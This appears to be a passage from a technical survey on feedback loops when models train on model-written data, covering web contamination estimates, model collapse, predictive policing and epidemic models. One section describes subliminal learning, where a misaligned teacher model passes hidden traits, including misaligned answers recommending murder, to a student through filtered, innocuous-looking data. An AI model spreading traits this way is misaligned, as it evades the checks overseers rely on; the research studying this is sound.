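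The two least-linked of the six groups account for about 79% of the increase in model-written text since December 2021. They also hold 70.5% of the pages, so most of this concentration reflects their size. But the model-written share also rose faster in these two groups, by 24 percentage points compared with 16 in the others. A developer who takes more text from well-linked sites would therefore collect less model-written text than the web average suggests.

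### What survives filtering

Developers discard most of what crawlers collect. For the open language model *Olmo 3* (2025), the first filters removed 84.9% of 252.6 billion documents, based on features such as web address, length, repetition and language. The effect on q depends on how often each kind of page survives. If a fraction s₁ of model-written pages and a fraction s₂ of human-written pages get through, the share in the training data is

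q·s₁ / (q·s₁ + (1 − q)·s₂)

If 24% of the web is model-written, the model-written share of training data is also 24% when model-written and human-written pages survive filtering equally often. It rises to 39% if model-written pages survive twice as often as human-written ones and falls to 14% if they survive half as often. Knowing how much text the filters remove in total doesn't help estimate this share, because only the ratio of the survival rates s₁ and s₂ matters.

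Most crude machine output doesn't make it into training data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that FineWeb, a large open training corpus, keeps about 3% of archived pages from a tool that traps crawlers in endless nonsense. Language models write fluent text, so their pages are probably much harder to filter out.

An audit of the Slovak part of FineWeb2, a multilingual successor to FineWeb, found machine-generated text in the corpus. Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, had a language-model agent search 26.5 million documents for systematic defects and write a simple test for each. A native speaker then labelled samples without knowing where they came from. All three runs, which cost less than $3 each, found the same machine-generated content farm on free-hosting addresses.

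The farm's 1.4 million documents had passed the corpus's filters. They make up 5.3% of all documents but 12.3% of all words, because they are more than twice as long as average. They were rare before 2022 and reached 38.7% of the documents from a crawl in early 2023. The native speaker judged 14 of 19 labelled documents from the farm to be defective, compared with 2 of 25 from the corpus at large. These figures don't give q for the corpus, since the audit didn't count model-written pages elsewhere and the labels concern language and usefulness, not authorship. But the gap between the farm's two shares shows that anyone reporting a share should state whether it counts documents or words, and words matter more for training.

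Some filters may even favour model-written text, because their classifiers were trained on model output and could give higher scores to pages that sound like a chatbot. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that DCLM, another open data project, trained its quality classifier with model-generated instruction data as good examples and raw web text as bad ones. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages, relies on a classifier trained on a Llama 3 model's ratings.

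However, *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) finds that filters of this kind work by removing poor text, and that the text they keep doesn't closely resemble the good examples. The classifiers also picked up irrelevant features such as length. Neither finding shows whether s₁ is larger than s₂. A developer could find out by running known human-written and model-written pages on the same topics through the filter and counting how many of each pass.

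The share of model-written text in training data also depends on when the web was crawled. According to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), DCLM's raw pool, which predates 2023, probably contains little AI-generated text, and later crawls probably contain a growing share. A developer who mixes old and new crawls can therefore train on a much smaller share of model-written text than the current web contains. Deliberately adding model-generated text can make the share much larger.

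Outsiders can't calculate how much model-written text is in the training data of the leading commercial models. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) notes that some training sets are proprietary. The laboratories generally don't publish which crawls they used, how much weight they gave each source, which pages their filters removed or what share of the remaining text was written by models.

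### Screening a whole corpus

A developer with access to the data could run a page-by-page detector on a sample and correct the result as above. Another approach is to score a whole body of text at once, so that errors on single pages average out. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, do this in four steps:

1. Collect reference text from before generative AI was common.
2. Measure three features of the reference text and of the corpus: how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly the frequency of phrases falls from common to rare ones, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. Model-written text should have less variety, fewer rare phrases and less disagreement.
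3. Calculate how far the corpus lies from the reference text on all three features together, allowing for their normal spread and for correlations between them.
4. Flag the corpus if this distance exceeds a threshold that clean samples would rarely reach.

The score can be computed without examples from the model that wrote the text, but the evidence for it is limited. In the main test, Myakala and colleagues built 36 tiny corpora from hand-written sentences and repetitive templates. The combined score had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the share of template text, slightly below the 0.97 for vocabulary alone. Fluent text from a modern model would be a much harder test, but the largest generator they tried had only 135 million parameters.

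Setting the threshold on separate clean samples kept the false alarm rate between 4.4% and 6.7% across six kinds of text, close to the intended 5%. Without this step, the rate reached 21% for some of them. Most of the texts came from templates, so the rates could differ for legal or medical documents from real archives.

Even a reliable score of this kind would only rank corpora by how unusual they look, and wouldn't give q. To convert a score into a share, a developer would have to mix known amounts of model-written text into clean text and record the scores, and the resulting curve might differ for another generator. Removing suspicious text can also remove facts a model would otherwise learn. In a test with eight invented facts, one small model recalled six instead of all eight after 75% of the data was pruned, because the filter had begun to delete the documents that contained them.

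Screening is also slow. Myakala and colleagues estimate that their three language models would need at least 3,674 hours on a single processor core to screen a billion tokens (word fragments), though they had no graphics processor, which would have been faster. Running the models only on borderline text cut the computation by about 62%.

### The share from one particular model

None of these methods shows which model wrote a page. To calculate the gain of its own retraining loop, a developer needs to know what share of its training data its own models wrote. If 24% of a training set is model-written and the developer's models wrote a quarter of that, the share is 6%. Changing how those models write would directly alter only this 6%, although other companies' models may also have learned from their text. Dolezal and colleagues note that it is still unclear whether later models are harmed only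 by training on their own lineage's output, or whether text from many different models has the same effect.

A developer that logs or watermarks its model's outputs could search its training data for them. Copies that people have edited or translated would be harder to find, so the result would be a lower bound on the share of the training data that came from the model.

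## How training on model outputs compounds over generations

A model trained partly on its predecessor's outputs can inherit the predecessor's errors and add its own. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) derived a limit on how far such errors build up when people keep supplying new data. In their example, some users tag photos by hand, others post a model's tags, and the developer trains the next model on both.

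### A limit on accumulated bias

The first model learns only from human-labelled examples. In each later round, the developer adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the current model, then retrains on everything collected so far. Bias is the gap between the model's outputs and the human labels on a chosen statistic, such as the share of photos tagged "nurse".

The main premise is consistent calibration, which means that the model's average on the statistic stays within δ of the average in its training data, whatever labels those data contain. If this holds, the bias never exceeds δ(m + k)/m.

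To see why, let q = k/(m + k) be the model-labelled share of new data. After many rounds, it is also the share of all the data. If the model's bias settles at b, the training data have a bias of q·b, because the human labels have none. Training adds at most δ, so in the worst case

b = q·b + δ, which gives b = δ/(1 − q)

Since 1 − q = m/(m + k), this is the same bound. It is also the total amplification from the first section, with g = q and a constant push of δ. A developer who trained only on the newest batch would have a gain of exactly q per round. Keeping the old data slows the drift but doesn't change its limit.

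| Model-labelled share of new data, q | Largest possible bias |
|---|---|
| 0.24 | 1.3δ |
| 0.5 | 2δ |
| 0.8 | 5δ |

The first row uses the previous section's estimated share of model-written web pages, but that 24% can't be used directly as q. It describes all pages online before any filtering, while q is a share of new training examples. The formula also assumes that one model wrote all the machine labels. If a developer's own models wrote only 6% of its new data, its loop would amplify δ by a factor of 1.06. Finally, the formula assumes that the model labels a fixed kind of input and that all of its labels return to the data, but chatbots also influence what people write about, and people edit and select outputs before posting them.

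### Why sampling is more stable than picking the likeliest answer

Suppose two thirds of a set of photos show nurses, the rest show doctors, and nothing in the photos distinguishes the two. A classifier that maximises accuracy labels everyone a nurse, so δ is 33 percentage points. If half of all new labels come from this classifier, the share of nurses in the data rises from 67% towards 83%. A model that samples its labels, choosing "nurse" at random two thirds of the time, keeps the share at 67%.

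Some classifiers behave like samplers even though they always choose the most likely label. A network that fits its training labels exactly also learns the accidental ones, so its predictions for a group of photos it can't tell apart tend to reproduce the mix of labels that such photos have in the training data. Taori and Hashimoto use this conjecture, known as distributional generalization, to explain why some of their experiments were stable.

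In the first experiment, half of the images showed dogs. The dataset started with 50,000 images and grew by 5,000 in each of 90 rounds. The share that the model labelled as dogs rose by 0.8 percentage points with q = 0.8 and by 0.3 points with q = 0.5. Accuracy improved by 1.6 and 2.4 points respectively, because the dataset grew tenfold. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the growing bias.

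The bias stayed well below the bound, partly because more data made δ smaller. When the researchers kept δ from shrinking by training each model on a random 50,000 of the images collected so far, the bias grew more and came closer to the bound. The maximum possible bias also grows slowly over the rounds. At q = 0.8, the round-by-round version of the formula gives a maximum of only about 2.5δ after 90 rounds, half of the eventual 5δ.

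The second experiment used photos of activities such as cooking, in categories where about 70% of the people were labelled "female". The first model labelled 90% of them female, so δ was about 20 points. After 16 rounds, the female share was 97% with q = 0.8 and 95% with q = 0.5. The bound was useless here, since it allowed shares of 170% and 110%. Most of the distortion came from the first training, which added 20 points. Feedback added another 7 points with q = 0.8 and 5 with q = 0.5. In categories with mostly male labels, the bias grew toward male labels, and the female share fell below 10%.

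In the third experiment, the small language model GPT-2 completed sentences from the web, and 80% of the new examples in each round were its own completions. Taori and Hashimoto compared nucleus sampling, which picks each word at random from the most likely candidates, with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation as a whole. They used the number of quotation marks as a simple measure of repetitive text.

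| Method | Quotation marks per completion at first | After 13 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Beam search | 2.5 | 5.7 |
| Beam search with an overfitted model | About 0.6 | 0.8 |

With ordinary beam search, repetition exceeded the bound. The researchers estimated δ from the first model alone, but the bound's premise requires calibration on every dataset in the loop, which is not guaranteed for beam search.

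The model in the last row was deliberately overfitted by training it for five times as many passes over the data. This made it behave more like a sampler and nearly stopped the growth in repetition. But its perplexity on new text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, rose from 32 to 599. It also copied more, with 25% of its five-word sequences appearing in the training data, up from 11%. The result supports the calibration explanation, but few developers would accept such a model.

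### Model collapse when outputs replace the data

Language models can supply whole documents as well as labels, so rare words, facts and styles can disappear from the training data. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues call this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). A model loses information about rare cases in early collapse, and by late collapse its outputs barely resemble the original data and often vary much less.

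Chance alone can cause the loss. If a fact appears in one text out of 1,000, a sample of 1,000 texts has a 37% chance of not containing it. A model trained only on a sample without the fact can't pass it on, and later generations can't recover it. Shumailov and colleagues prove that if each generation fits a normal distribution to a fixed number of samples from the one before, the variance eventually shrinks to zero. Limits on what a model can represent and flaws in training also add errors.

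They also fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text, then trained each generation on its predecessor's output. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. Performance fell only slightly in a second set of runs that mixed in a random 10% of the original data at each generation. These runs also used ten passes over the data instead of five, so the original data may not account for the whole difference.

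The models generated their text by beam search, which may have sped up the decline. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that errors grew faster when models sampled at a temperature of 0.3, which favours likely words, than at 1.0, which follows the model's probabilities. Errors still grew at 1.0, so the sampling method can't be the only cause.

### Replacing or accumulating data

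Gerstgrasser and colleagues argue that new text on the web usually joins the old text instead of replacing it. They trained sequences of small language models from scratch on simple children's stories. Each model generated as many stories as the original dataset contained. The error on original stories rose with every generation when the generated stories replaced the previous ones, but stayed level or fell when they were added to all earlier data, including the originals.

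A linear regression shows why. Let w(n) be the estimate in generation n and e(n) the random error from one new batch of data. With replacement,

w(n) = w(n−1) + e(n)

With accumulation, the new batch makes up only 1/n of the data, so

w(n) = w(n−1) + e(n)/n

The gain is 1 under both replacement and accumulation, because nothing corrects old errors. The two differ in the size of the new errors. These errors are independent, so their average squares add up. After n generations, the average squared error is n times the first generation's under replacement, but only 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² times under accumulation, a factor that never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

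This limit depends on the errors being random. If each round of training adds a bias of δ in the same direction, the total bias under accumulation is δ(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n), which grows slowly but without limit. Taori and Hashimoto's bound also becomes infinite when no new human data arrive (m = 0).

| Training data in each generation | Squared random error after 10 generations (first = 1) | Bias after 10 generations | Eventually |
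|---|---|---|---|
| Latest outputs only, same amount each time | 10 | 10δ | Both grow without limit |
| Latest outputs only, amount growing in proportion to n | 2.9 | 10δ | Both grow without limit |
| Original data and all outputs so far | 1.55 | 2.9δ | Random error levels off, bias keeps growing |
| Half latest outputs, half new human data | 1.3 | 2δ | Both level off |

Accumulating data therefore protects well against random errors, but only new human data or some other correction stops a persistent bias. This may explain why the error rose slowly even with accumulated data when the same researchers trained image generators on photos of faces, and why details such as glasses disappeared.

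### What a small share of model output does

In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) found that as little as 1% synthetic data can cause collapse. They define collapse differently, as the point beyond which more training data no longer improves the model. Their analysis covers a single round of training on a mix of real and synthetic data, so collapse in this sense doesn't require repeated generations.

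For linear regression with d parameters and n examples, the error is approximately

σ²·d/n + q²·c²

where σ² is the noise in the labels and c² measures how far the synthetic labels are systematically wrong. The first term shrinks as n grows, but the second doesn't, so the error can't fall below q²c² if the developer keeps q fixed.

With σ² and c² both equal to 1, a synthetic share of 1% adds an error of 0.0001. That error matters only once the first term has fallen to about the same size, which takes 10,000 examples per parameter. With a 24% share, this happens at about 17 examples per parameter. So even a 1% share eventually limits improvement, but the damage may be negligible at the amounts of data a developer uses.

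Gerstgrasser and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion because their synthetic labels contain only random errors, which average out in larger datasets. Dohmatob and colleagues assume a systematic error that never averages out. The two results are compatible, and which one better describes a real model depends on how much of its error is systematic. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can induce collapse. This is true if collapse means a limit on improvement, but it doesn't imply that each generation will be worse than the last.

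The evidence from language models is weaker than the theory. Dohmatob and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on mixtures of simple stories and a model's imitations of them. With a moderate share of imitations, the models improved more slowly as data was added. The researchers expected the improvement to plateau at larger scale.

### How much human data keeps the loop stable

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is unavoidable when synthetic data fully replace real data, but notes that even 1% real data changes the result qualitatively. In Taori and Hashimoto's formula, 1% new human data means q = 0.99, so the loop is stable but can still settle at a bias of up to 100δ.

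Without human data, a developer can limit random errors by making each synthetic dataset larger than the last. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) proves for simple models that collapse occurs unless the datasets grow fast enough or the developer keeps the earlier ones. In the regression example, each generation adds a squared error inversely proportional to the size of its dataset. With relative sizes of 1, 2, 3 and so on, the total error still grows without limit, but sizes of 1, 4, 9 and so on keep it below 1.65 times the first generation's error. The tenth generation would then need 100 times the original amount of data, and a bias of δ per generation would still add up to 10δ.

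Model outputs can also carry useful information from earlier human data. *LLM Web Dynamics* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that the best weight on human data when estimating a mean is 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. If each round has equal amounts of new human data and outputs from the last model, this weight makes the variance 38% lower than using the new human data alone. Keeping all the earlier human data would reduce the variance further.

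*Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent threshold. It treats a model as a list of probabilities for possible outputs and uses the Fisher-Rao distance to measure how far the model has moved from a stable state. Two distributions with no outcome in common are always π/2 apart in Fisher-Rao distance, but their Euclidean distance can be close to zero if each is spread over many outcomes.

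Let μ be the number of new human examples per synthetic one. If training itself adds no error, their theorem guarantees stability when

μ > 2/(T·p·p*)

where T is the sampling temperature, p is the smallest probability in the human data, and p* is the smallest in the stable state. For a fair coin and T = 1, μ must exceed 8. For 1,000 equally likely outcomes, it must exceed two million. Marchi and colleagues conclude that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied.

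However, the amount of human data given by the theorem is sufficient, but can be far more than necessary. At T = 1, the model samples from its own probabilities, so its outputs don't bias the coin in either direction. Any positive amount of human data then pulls the model back towards 50%, as the paper's equation shows.

Lower temperatures create a real threshold. At T = 0.5, a model that gives heads a probability of 51% produces heads 52% of the time. Sampling doubles the deviation from 50%, so the gain is 2q, and the loop returns to 50% only if q is below 0.5. In general, a coin loop is stable near 50% when q is below T. At T = 0.5, stability takes slightly more than one human example per synthetic one, while the theorem requires more than 16. The amount of human data needed therefore depends heavily on how the model generates its outputs.

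Rare content can also disappear while the average stays stable. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) uses measurements from one generation to forecast the probability that a model's coverage of a rare category will fall below a chosen fraction of its original level. The forecast allows for coverage to recover between generations, which is realistic when new human data keep arriving.

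Different models can also become more alike by reading each other's text. Wang and colleagues gave three small models from Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral a shared pool of 20 posts about cryptocurrencies. In each round, every model read a random half of the pool and added one sentence about Bitcoin's prospects. Over 60 rounds, a measure of the difference between their answers fell from about 20 to 5. No model was retrained, so this was a serving loop. The models also read about ten times as many posts per round at the end as at the start, so some of the convergence may come from sharing more text, regardless of who wrote it.

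### Outputs that pass a check

Developers rarely train on everything a model writes. In a common method, a model attempts many solutions to a task and then trains on the successful ones. Suppose a model answers 60% of maths problems correctly, and a checker accepts every correct answer and 10% of the wrong ones. About 94% of the accepted answers are correct, so the next model learns from better data than the first model's unfiltered answers. The improvement comes from the checker, which adds information from outside the loop, much as new human data do.

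Marchi and colleagues note that checking takes a lot of computation and depends heavily on the checker's quality. A poor checker can make the loop worse. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites evidence that biased selection can speed up collapse. Even a perfect checker can narrow the data, because problems the model never solves drop out. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a proof that models trained repeatedly on curated outputs come to optimise human preferences, which is an improvement only if the curators prefer accurate and varied answers.

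Repeated learning can also produce useful structure without a checker. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* predicts that successive learners can converge on a stable, structured dataset. The theory covers linear networks and, according to the paper, still has to be extended to nonlinear ones.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A checker that tests answers may miss other traits of the model that wrote them, and a model trained on those answers can pick up the traits. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) call this subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except numbers and punctuation, then used 10,000 of the sequences to fine-tune a "student" that had started as the same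 model, GPT-4.1 nano. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training.

Harmful behaviour can spread in the same way. Cloud and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which also made it misaligned in unrelated conversations. They then had it solve school maths problems and kept only the solutions that had the correct answer and showed no sign of misalignment. A student model trained on these solutions gave misaligned answers, some of which recommended murder, to about 8% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers.

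The effect requires the teacher and student to have the same or closely matched base models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly have the same starting parameters, passed traits to each other, but other pairs of different models did not do so reliably. This suggests that the numbers contained no hidden reference to owls, since any capable model should have been able to pick one up. Showing the student the same data in its prompt, without training, also failed to pass on the trait.

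A short calculation shows why it matters whether teacher and student start from the same parameters. Suppose they do, and training moves the teacher by a small step v. Let J be the matrix describing how the model's outputs on some unrelated data change with its parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by Jv, and one small training step to imitate them moves the student in the direction JᵀJv. The inner product of this direction with v is ‖Jv‖², which can't be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher or at right angles to the teacher's step, whatever the data are about. The argument fails if the two models start from different parameters.

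The calculation gives the direction of the effect but not its size, which has varied across later studies. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found a strong effect in Qwen models, a weaker one in Gemma and almost none in Ministral. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found transmission in all eight new tasks it tested, but with large differences between traits. When the task was to write summaries, a preference for whales transferred almost completely, while one for giraffes did not transfer at all. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher's trait can also strengthen different traits in the student, and that these effects form clusters.

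*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) poses the most serious challenge. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters. In this study, transmission was strongest at intermediate sizes of the added set and disappeared when the researchers trained all of the model's parameters. It also depended on using similar prompts in training and testing. The experiments on the eight new tasks also used LoRA, so they don't resolve this objection. Cloud and colleagues found a related effect in a small image classifier, which doesn't use language prompts, so the general mechanism seems real even if it is fragile in language models.

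For a retraining loop, the most important condition is that the teacher and student share a base model. This holds when a developer repeatedly fine-tunes the same base model on its own outputs, but usually not when each generation is trained from new starting parameters. The owl experiment covers only one generation, and all of its fine-tuning data came from the teacher. To measure the gain for a trait, a developer could run the same two-group comparison as for other retraining loops, using teachers that differ only in how strongly they show the trait and mixing in the usual share of other data.

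## When a loop runs away, and how to tell in time

Models can pass traits to one another, and the web mixes text from many of them, so measuring each loop separately may not show whether a disturbance will grow. The gains of several coupled loops form a matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the change in model i's next output per unit change in model j's current output. Each eigenvalue is the factor by which one round multiplies a disturbance that keeps the same proportions across the models. Every disturbance dies out if all the eigenvalues are below 1 in absolute value, and some disturbance grows if any is above 1. For a single retraining loop, ε < γ/β is enough to keep the gain below 1.

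### Two stable loops that run away together

Two models can run away together even if each is stable alone. For example, each might have a gain of 0.6 on its own and also read the other's output, with a cross gain of 0.5. If an outside event raises both outputs by 1, each is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 higher in the next round, and the disturbance keeps growing by 10% per round. If the event raises one output by 1 and lowers the other by 1, the effects largely cancel, and only 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 of the disturbance remains after one round. The pair's eigenvalues are therefore 1.1 and 0.1.

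Influence in one direction can't cause this. If the first model reads the second but the second doesn't read the first, the largest eigenvalue stays at 0.6. But weak links in both directions can cause it if there are enough of them. Ten models with gains of 0.2, and cross gains of 0.1 between every pair, also have a largest eigenvalue of 0.2 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.1.

An engineer who adds noise to one of the two models and looks only at its next output will measure a gain of 0.6 and miss the danger, which appears in later rounds. Over four rounds, the effect of the noise on that model would be 0.6, 0.36, 0.22 and 0.13 if the model ran alone, but in the coupled pair the effect grows from 0.6 to 0.61, 0.67 and 0.73.

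### Loops that look calm at their limit

Some limit eventually stops a runaway loop, and the loop then looks stable. For example, suppose a loop multiplies its output by 1.2 each round until the output reaches a maximum of 10. A disturbance of 1 reaches the maximum after 13 rounds. If someone then lowers the output to 9.9, the next output is still 10, because 1.2 × 9.9 is above the maximum. A test with small noise would therefore measure a gain of 0.

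The operator can reveal the problem with a larger push, such as resetting the output to 1 for a random subset of cases. An output driven up by the loop will climb back by 20% per round, while one that was high for outside reasons would return to its earlier level at once.

Accuracy can also be misleading. In *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning*, Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024) model repeated retraining on data that contain earlier predictions. They prove conditions under which the model's errors shrink towards zero, which they call a positive feedback loop. If every buyer paid exactly what a property website estimated, its estimates would show no error, but its gain would be 1 because each new model would copy the last one's mistakes. In their experiments, they track how tightly the errors cluster around zero. Tighter clustering could be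 a warning sign, although a model that is getting better would produce it too.

### Why simulated patrols concentrate

In predictive policing, software uses past crime records to choose where to send patrols. The patrols then record crimes in those places, and the records influence the next choice. A 2016 simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, based on drug crime in Oakland, found that PredPol, a widely used system, kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain this with an urn of coloured balls, where each colour stands for one of two areas:

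1. Draw a ball at random, send the only officer to the area of that colour, and put the ball back.
2. If the officer finds a crime, add another ball of the same colour.
3. Repeat the next day.

When both areas have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the long-run share of patrols in the first area is equally likely to be any value between 0% and 100%. Ensign and colleagues prove that when visits find a crime 10% of the time in the first area and 11% in the second, all patrols eventually go to the second area.

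This happens because an area with more patrols produces more records even if its crime rate is the same, and a higher crime rate increases the records further. If the police used only the latest round's records, the ratio of patrols in the second area to patrols in the first would be multiplied by 1.1 each round, and the second area would have 90% of the patrols after about 23 rounds. The gain is 1.1 when the second area has almost no patrols, so a small share grows. It is 0.91 when the second area has nearly all of them, so the loop would look stable if measured at that stage.

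How long a system keeps old records greatly affects how fast its loop runs away. In an urn that keeps every ball, starting with one of each colour, the second area would typically need about 31 billion recorded crimes to reach a 90% share, and early luck would matter far more than the difference in crime rates. Ensign and colleagues simulated the two Oakland areas with the most recorded drug crime, removing 1% of the balls each day to imitate PredPol's limited memory. Based on estimated drug use, the busier area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but its share approached 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

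Those simulations used only crimes that officers discovered. Residents also report crimes, whether or not a patrol is nearby, and these reports weaken the loop. With equal weight on reported and discovered crimes, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the busier area about 60% of patrols. This allocation is stable but still incorrect.

### Correcting the records

To correct the loop, Ensign and colleagues propose discarding discovered crimes more often in areas with more patrols. After each discovery, the police draw a second ball and keep the record only if the two balls differ in colour. If 90% of patrols go to area A, the police keep 10% of the discoveries there and 90% of those in area B. The expected numbers of kept records are then proportional to 0.9 × 0.1 × A's crime rate and 0.1 × 0.9 × B's crime rate. The patrol shares cancel out of the ratio, so the gain from patrols to new records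 falls to zero.

In the simulations, the corrected urn settled near the true shares. PredPol also fluctuated around them once the researchers filtered its input in the same way, without changing the software. When the data include residents' reports, only the discovered crimes should be filtered, since the reports don't depend on patrols.

The method discards a lot of data. With patrols split 90 to 10 and equal crime rates, it drops 82% of discoveries. It also can't recover information about an area that nobody visits. Its most doubtful assumption is that officers find crimes in proportion to how many occur. If they search people twice as aggressively in one area and so find twice as many crimes per visit, the corrected system will treat that area as having twice the crime. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that the correction might fail if this assumption is wrong.

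### What real patrols show

The main field evidence against biased predictions comes from a randomised trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between 2011 and 2013. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, compared days when officers received a map from an algorithm with days when they received one from a human analyst. Each map marked twenty 500-by-500-foot boxes, and officers didn't know whether it came from the algorithm or the analyst.

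| Division | Arrests in analysts' boxes | Arrests in algorithm's boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 |

The North Hollywood figure for the algorithm is adjusted for a difference in the number of days. Arrests roughly doubled in the algorithm's boxes, but so did reported crimes, and the racial mix of arrests did not differ significantly. The trial is therefore evidence, though not very precise, against the claim that this algorithm immediately produced more racially skewed arrests than analysts did. In Southwest, Black people made up 70% of those arrested in the analysts' boxes and 76% in the algorithm's, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −4 to 17 percentage points.

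The trial can't rebut the urn model, because the algorithm learned from reported burglaries and car crime, not arrests. If it had learned from arrests, the doubling could have started a strong loop. The trial also switched between maps from day to day, so crimes reported on one kind of day could influence both kinds of map later. Such feedback would largely cancel out of the comparison, as in an A/B test with pooled data. Brantingham and colleagues themselves say that pessimism may be warranted if a system uses arrests or crimes that police have discretion over. They disclose in the journal version that two of the three researchers co-founded and direct PredPol.

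Patrols can also deter crime, which weakens the loop or makes its gain negative. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) used a change in a large American jurisdiction's PredPol settings as a natural experiment. In November 2019, the police added two types of burglary to the crimes on which their daily maps were based. The software kept calculating the boxes from the old settings but didn't show them to officers, so these boxes provided a comparison group with similar predicted risk.

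Sending officers to a box reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes per shift, compared with an average of 9.3. But calls about gunshots rose by about 0.5 per 1,000, roughly doubling, perhaps because officers were there to hear the shots or residents were more willing to call. Both kinds of incident can affect later predictions, so Jabri concludes that the direction of the loop depends on which crimes the software counts. The estimates cover only the link from predictions to records, and Jabri had no data on where officers went.

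Replacing the algorithm with an older method doesn't necessarily remove the loop. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation of 300 days in Baltimore to compare PredPol with hot-spot policing, which sends patrols wherever recent crimes were densest. Patrols became less evenly spread across neighbourhoods in all eight PredPol scenarios, in six of eight with hot spots based on a month of records, and in three of eight with hot spots based on a longer history. Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol was still more accurate and usually fairer.

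These results don't isolate the effect of feedback, because the simulation used real crime records whose distribution also changed over time. It also assumed that patrols never deter crime, which Jabri's results contradict. In a real city, the loop might therefore be weaker than in the simulation, or reversed for some crimes.

### An epidemic model of contaminated data

Loops between language models are similarly hard to interpret, because a total can grow without feedback. Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, describes the spread of synthetic text as an epidemic with two populations, datasets and models. A dataset counts as infected when its share of synthetic text is high enough to harm models trained on it. Infection spreads from models to datasets and from datasets to models. Filtering or retraining can cure an infected dataset or model, and old datasets and models drop out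 of use.

Let β_D be the monthly rate at which models contaminate datasets, and β_M the rate at which datasets contaminate models. The monthly cure rates are γ_D and γ_M, and the rates of dropping out are μ_D and μ_M. (This γ and β have nothing to do with the curvature and smoothness of a loss.) Wang's baseline has 250 datasets and 100 models, and the reproduction number follows in three steps:

1. An infected model stays infected for an average of 1/(γ_M + μ_M) = 1/(0.06 + 0.03), or 11.1 months. While nearly all datasets are clean, it infects 0.216 × 250/100 × 11.1 = 6 of them.
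2. An infected dataset stays infected for an average of 1/(γ_D + μ_D) = 1/(0.099 + 0.02), or 8.4 months. It infects 0.34 × 100/250 × 8.4 = 1.14 models.
3. One infected model therefore leads to 6 × 1.14 = 6.86 newly infected models. The population sizes cancel out of this product.

The reproduction number is the square root of the product:

R₀ = √(β_D·β_M / ((γ_D + μ_D)(γ_M + μ_M))) = √6.86 = 2.62

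The square root makes R₀ an average over the two steps, from models to datasets and from datasets to models. A full round from model to model multiplies the infection by R₀², or 6.86, which is the number to compare with g. R₀ and R₀² cross 1 at the same point, so the condition for runaway is the same for both.

The baseline values are much less secure than the formula. Wang calls the calibration illustrative and warns that it doesn't measure the real ecosystem. It uses six estimates of the share of web text that AI wrote or altered, rising from 5% in January 2023 to 74% in April 2025. The 74% figure is a projection from the earlier estimates. Visokay and colleagues' corrected estimate for August 2026 was only 24%, though the two estimates may cover different kinds of page.

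Wang fits an exponential curve to the six numbers and turns its monthly growth rate, about 0.098, directly into an infection rate:

β_D = 0.098 + γ_D + μ_D = 0.217

This assumes that contagion caused all the growth. But more people adopting AI tools each month could produce the same growth, and if no model ever trained on the results, the gain would be zero. The assumption also nearly guarantees that the formula will show an epidemic. Even if the share of AI text had not grown at all, the formula would give β_D = 0.119 and R₀ = 1.94. With the other parameters at their baseline values, R₀ falls below 1 only if AI text is shrinking by more than about 8% a month.

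The calibrated model also fails to reproduce the data it is based on. Its equations imply that infections initially grow by about 18% a month, while the fitted curve grows by 10%. In the long run, 11% of the datasets in the model are infected (28.1 of 250). This rises to about 25% in the version Wang recommends, where cleaned datasets can become infected again. Neither figure is close to 74%, although the share of datasets above a threshold and the share of text written by AI are different quantities.

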